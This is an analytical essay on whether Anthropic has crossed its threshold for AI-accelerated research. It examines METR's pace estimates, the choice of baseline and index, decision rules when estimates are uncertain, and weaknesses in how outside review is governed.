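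The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
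| with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. That easily meets the requirement that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, but it complicates the comparison with progress without AI. If the pace is 1.9 and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The actual pace is then only 1.6 times what Anthropic would expect without AI. This subtraction may overstate the pace without AI, since research might have slowed as easy ideas ran out. Even so, a doubled trend can leave half of the second clause in doubt.

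Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a real difficulty, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

### Met on expectation

Anthropic changed its position within three weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public:

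| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | it had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | the company had met the threshold |

The third statement comes from the model's system card and the others from the filings, which Zinner compared. In the last one, Anthropic said it relied on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. So the company had met the threshold while its newest model had not. Both can be true because the doubling test concerns the pace of a whole series of models and allows for expectations.

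Counting expected progress toward this kind of threshold makes sense because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them. A tester who waits for a full year of doubled progress learns of it only after two years' worth of progress has happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR wasn't free to publish the forecasts it had seen.

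Forecasts in this area have also been poor. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. On 6 November, Cotra concluded that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and she had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic agreed four days later, though it based its conclusion on expectation.

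### The same models with a fivefold line

Nothing in the evidence makes 2 the natural place for the line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper that would base misuse limits on expected harm, puts the line for automated research at five times the baseline slope. It finds Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, at 3.29 or 2.66 times the baseline, depending on the comparison model. This is how the published estimates fare under four possible lines:

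| Estimate | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first comparison: 3.29 | crossed | crossed | crossed | below |
| Mythos Preview, second comparison: 2.66 | crossed | crossed | below | below |
| Anthropic's July indicator: 1.97 | crossed | below | below | below |
| METR, Anthropic's models: 1.9 | crossed | below | below | below |
| METR, all developers' models: 1.4 | below | below | below | below |

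A threshold of five times the baseline pace produces fewer false alarms, and all of these estimates are well below it. But it leaves little time to react, because Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months. Six months at double the baseline pace bring a year of ordinary progress, and six months at five times the pace bring two and a half years. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold pace would mean an effective scaleup of about 59,000-fold in one year.

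It may seem odd that a model from the spring is further over the line than Anthropic's whole series in October. The explanation is probably the period. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview landed about 5.8 points above that trend. If the model before it was exactly on the trend, the multiple depends on how much time passed between the two:

| Time between models | Gain at the old pace | Actual gain | Multiple |
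|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The same jump gives a speedup above or below 2x depending on how long a period it is spread over. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. A tester who followed only the Opus models would have seen no clear acceleration at that time.

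The choice of baseline matters just as much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue growth for leading AI companies: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. By the formula above, growth in 2026 was 1.8 times as fast as in 2024 but only 1.3 times as fast as in 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of capability, and part of the acceleration came from Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, becoming a larger share of the total. But with an index of capabilities, too, a tester who includes a recent, already accelerated year in the baseline will find less acceleration.

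Another open choice is which models to include in the calculation. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider with only public models would see a slower trend. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

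The mix of tests can also affect the result. Suppose coding is improving at 2.4 times its old pace and mathematics at 1.4 times. An index that weights them equally gives an overall pace of 1.9 times. If coding had 70% of the weight, the pace would be 2.1 times, and the threshold would be met without any change in the models. The AECI also relies on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the findings may not carry over to messier real work.

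### A line inside the margin of error

METR's main estimate is 0.1 below the threshold of 2, and its confidence interval is 1.3 wide. If that interval is read as a range of plausible values, the chance that the true pace exceeds 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on the shape of the distribution one assumes. The figure of 1.97 can't settle whether the pace exceeds 2, because it is only 0.03 below the threshold and the uncertainty about the baseline alone is many times larger than that.

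The verdict then depends mostly on who has to prove what:

| Rule | Verdict on 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
|---|---|
| crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | not crossed |
| crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | not crossed |
| crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | crossed |
| undecided if the interval contains 2 | undecided |

Anthropic applied the third rule to biological weapons in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out danger. The doubling test has no such rule. Anthropic has to "determine" that the threshold is met, but the policy doesn't specify how sure it must be.

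One graded alternative is to weigh the harm of missing a real crossing against the harm of taking precautions too early. If the first is four times as great, precautions are worthwhile once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 5. By that standard, METR's estimate justifies precautions, and so would a somewhat lower one. Whether the pace is 1.97 or 2.03 becomes unimportant.

Several smaller steps would also help. A developer could bring in outside reviewers at 1.5 times the baseline, tighten security at 2 and stop some internal uses at 3, so that a small difference in the measurement doesn't determine every safeguard. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter measures "may be sensible", but sets none for automated research.

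The drawback of a graded judgement is that a developer can always conclude that the situation does not yet call for the next step. METR could call the August wording uninformative because it could compare that wording with a stated factor of 2. If Anthropic had promised only to respond "in proportion" to acceleration, no outsider could have said how close it was to having to act. A sensible combination would keep the published number, add a published rule for uncertain cases, and fix the index and baseline years in advance.

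### Anthropic judges its own crossing

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about each risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterwards. The company has a reason to avoid finding that the threshold has been crossed, because that brings extra work and unwelcome attention, but it also has a reason to find that it has, because investors may like to hear that research is going twice as fast.

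The rule on outside review is partly circular. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic's leaders or trustees judge how significant the redactions are. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model fell just below the threshold, it could therefore also avoid the required review that might correct the mistake.

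Anthropic gave METR access before declaring that the threshold had been crossed, and METR took no payment. The trust can also request a review and has to approve the choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports and can raise concerns. These checks are useful, but they depend on continued cooperation. Brinsa notes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline its requests for data and remove non-public material from what it published.

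The November decision also leaves it unclear which duties now apply. The promises to delay development apply only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and Anthropic hasn't named one. Its plans for the threshold itself are clearer, and include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work that AI searches for threats, systematic tests of its models' goals, and reports on all this that at least one outsider reviews. None of these plans requires a halt. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

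Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should demand the full METR report. An outside body with access to the data could calculate the pace of progress the same way for every developer, using a baseline none of them had chosen, but it would still have to decide where to set the threshold.
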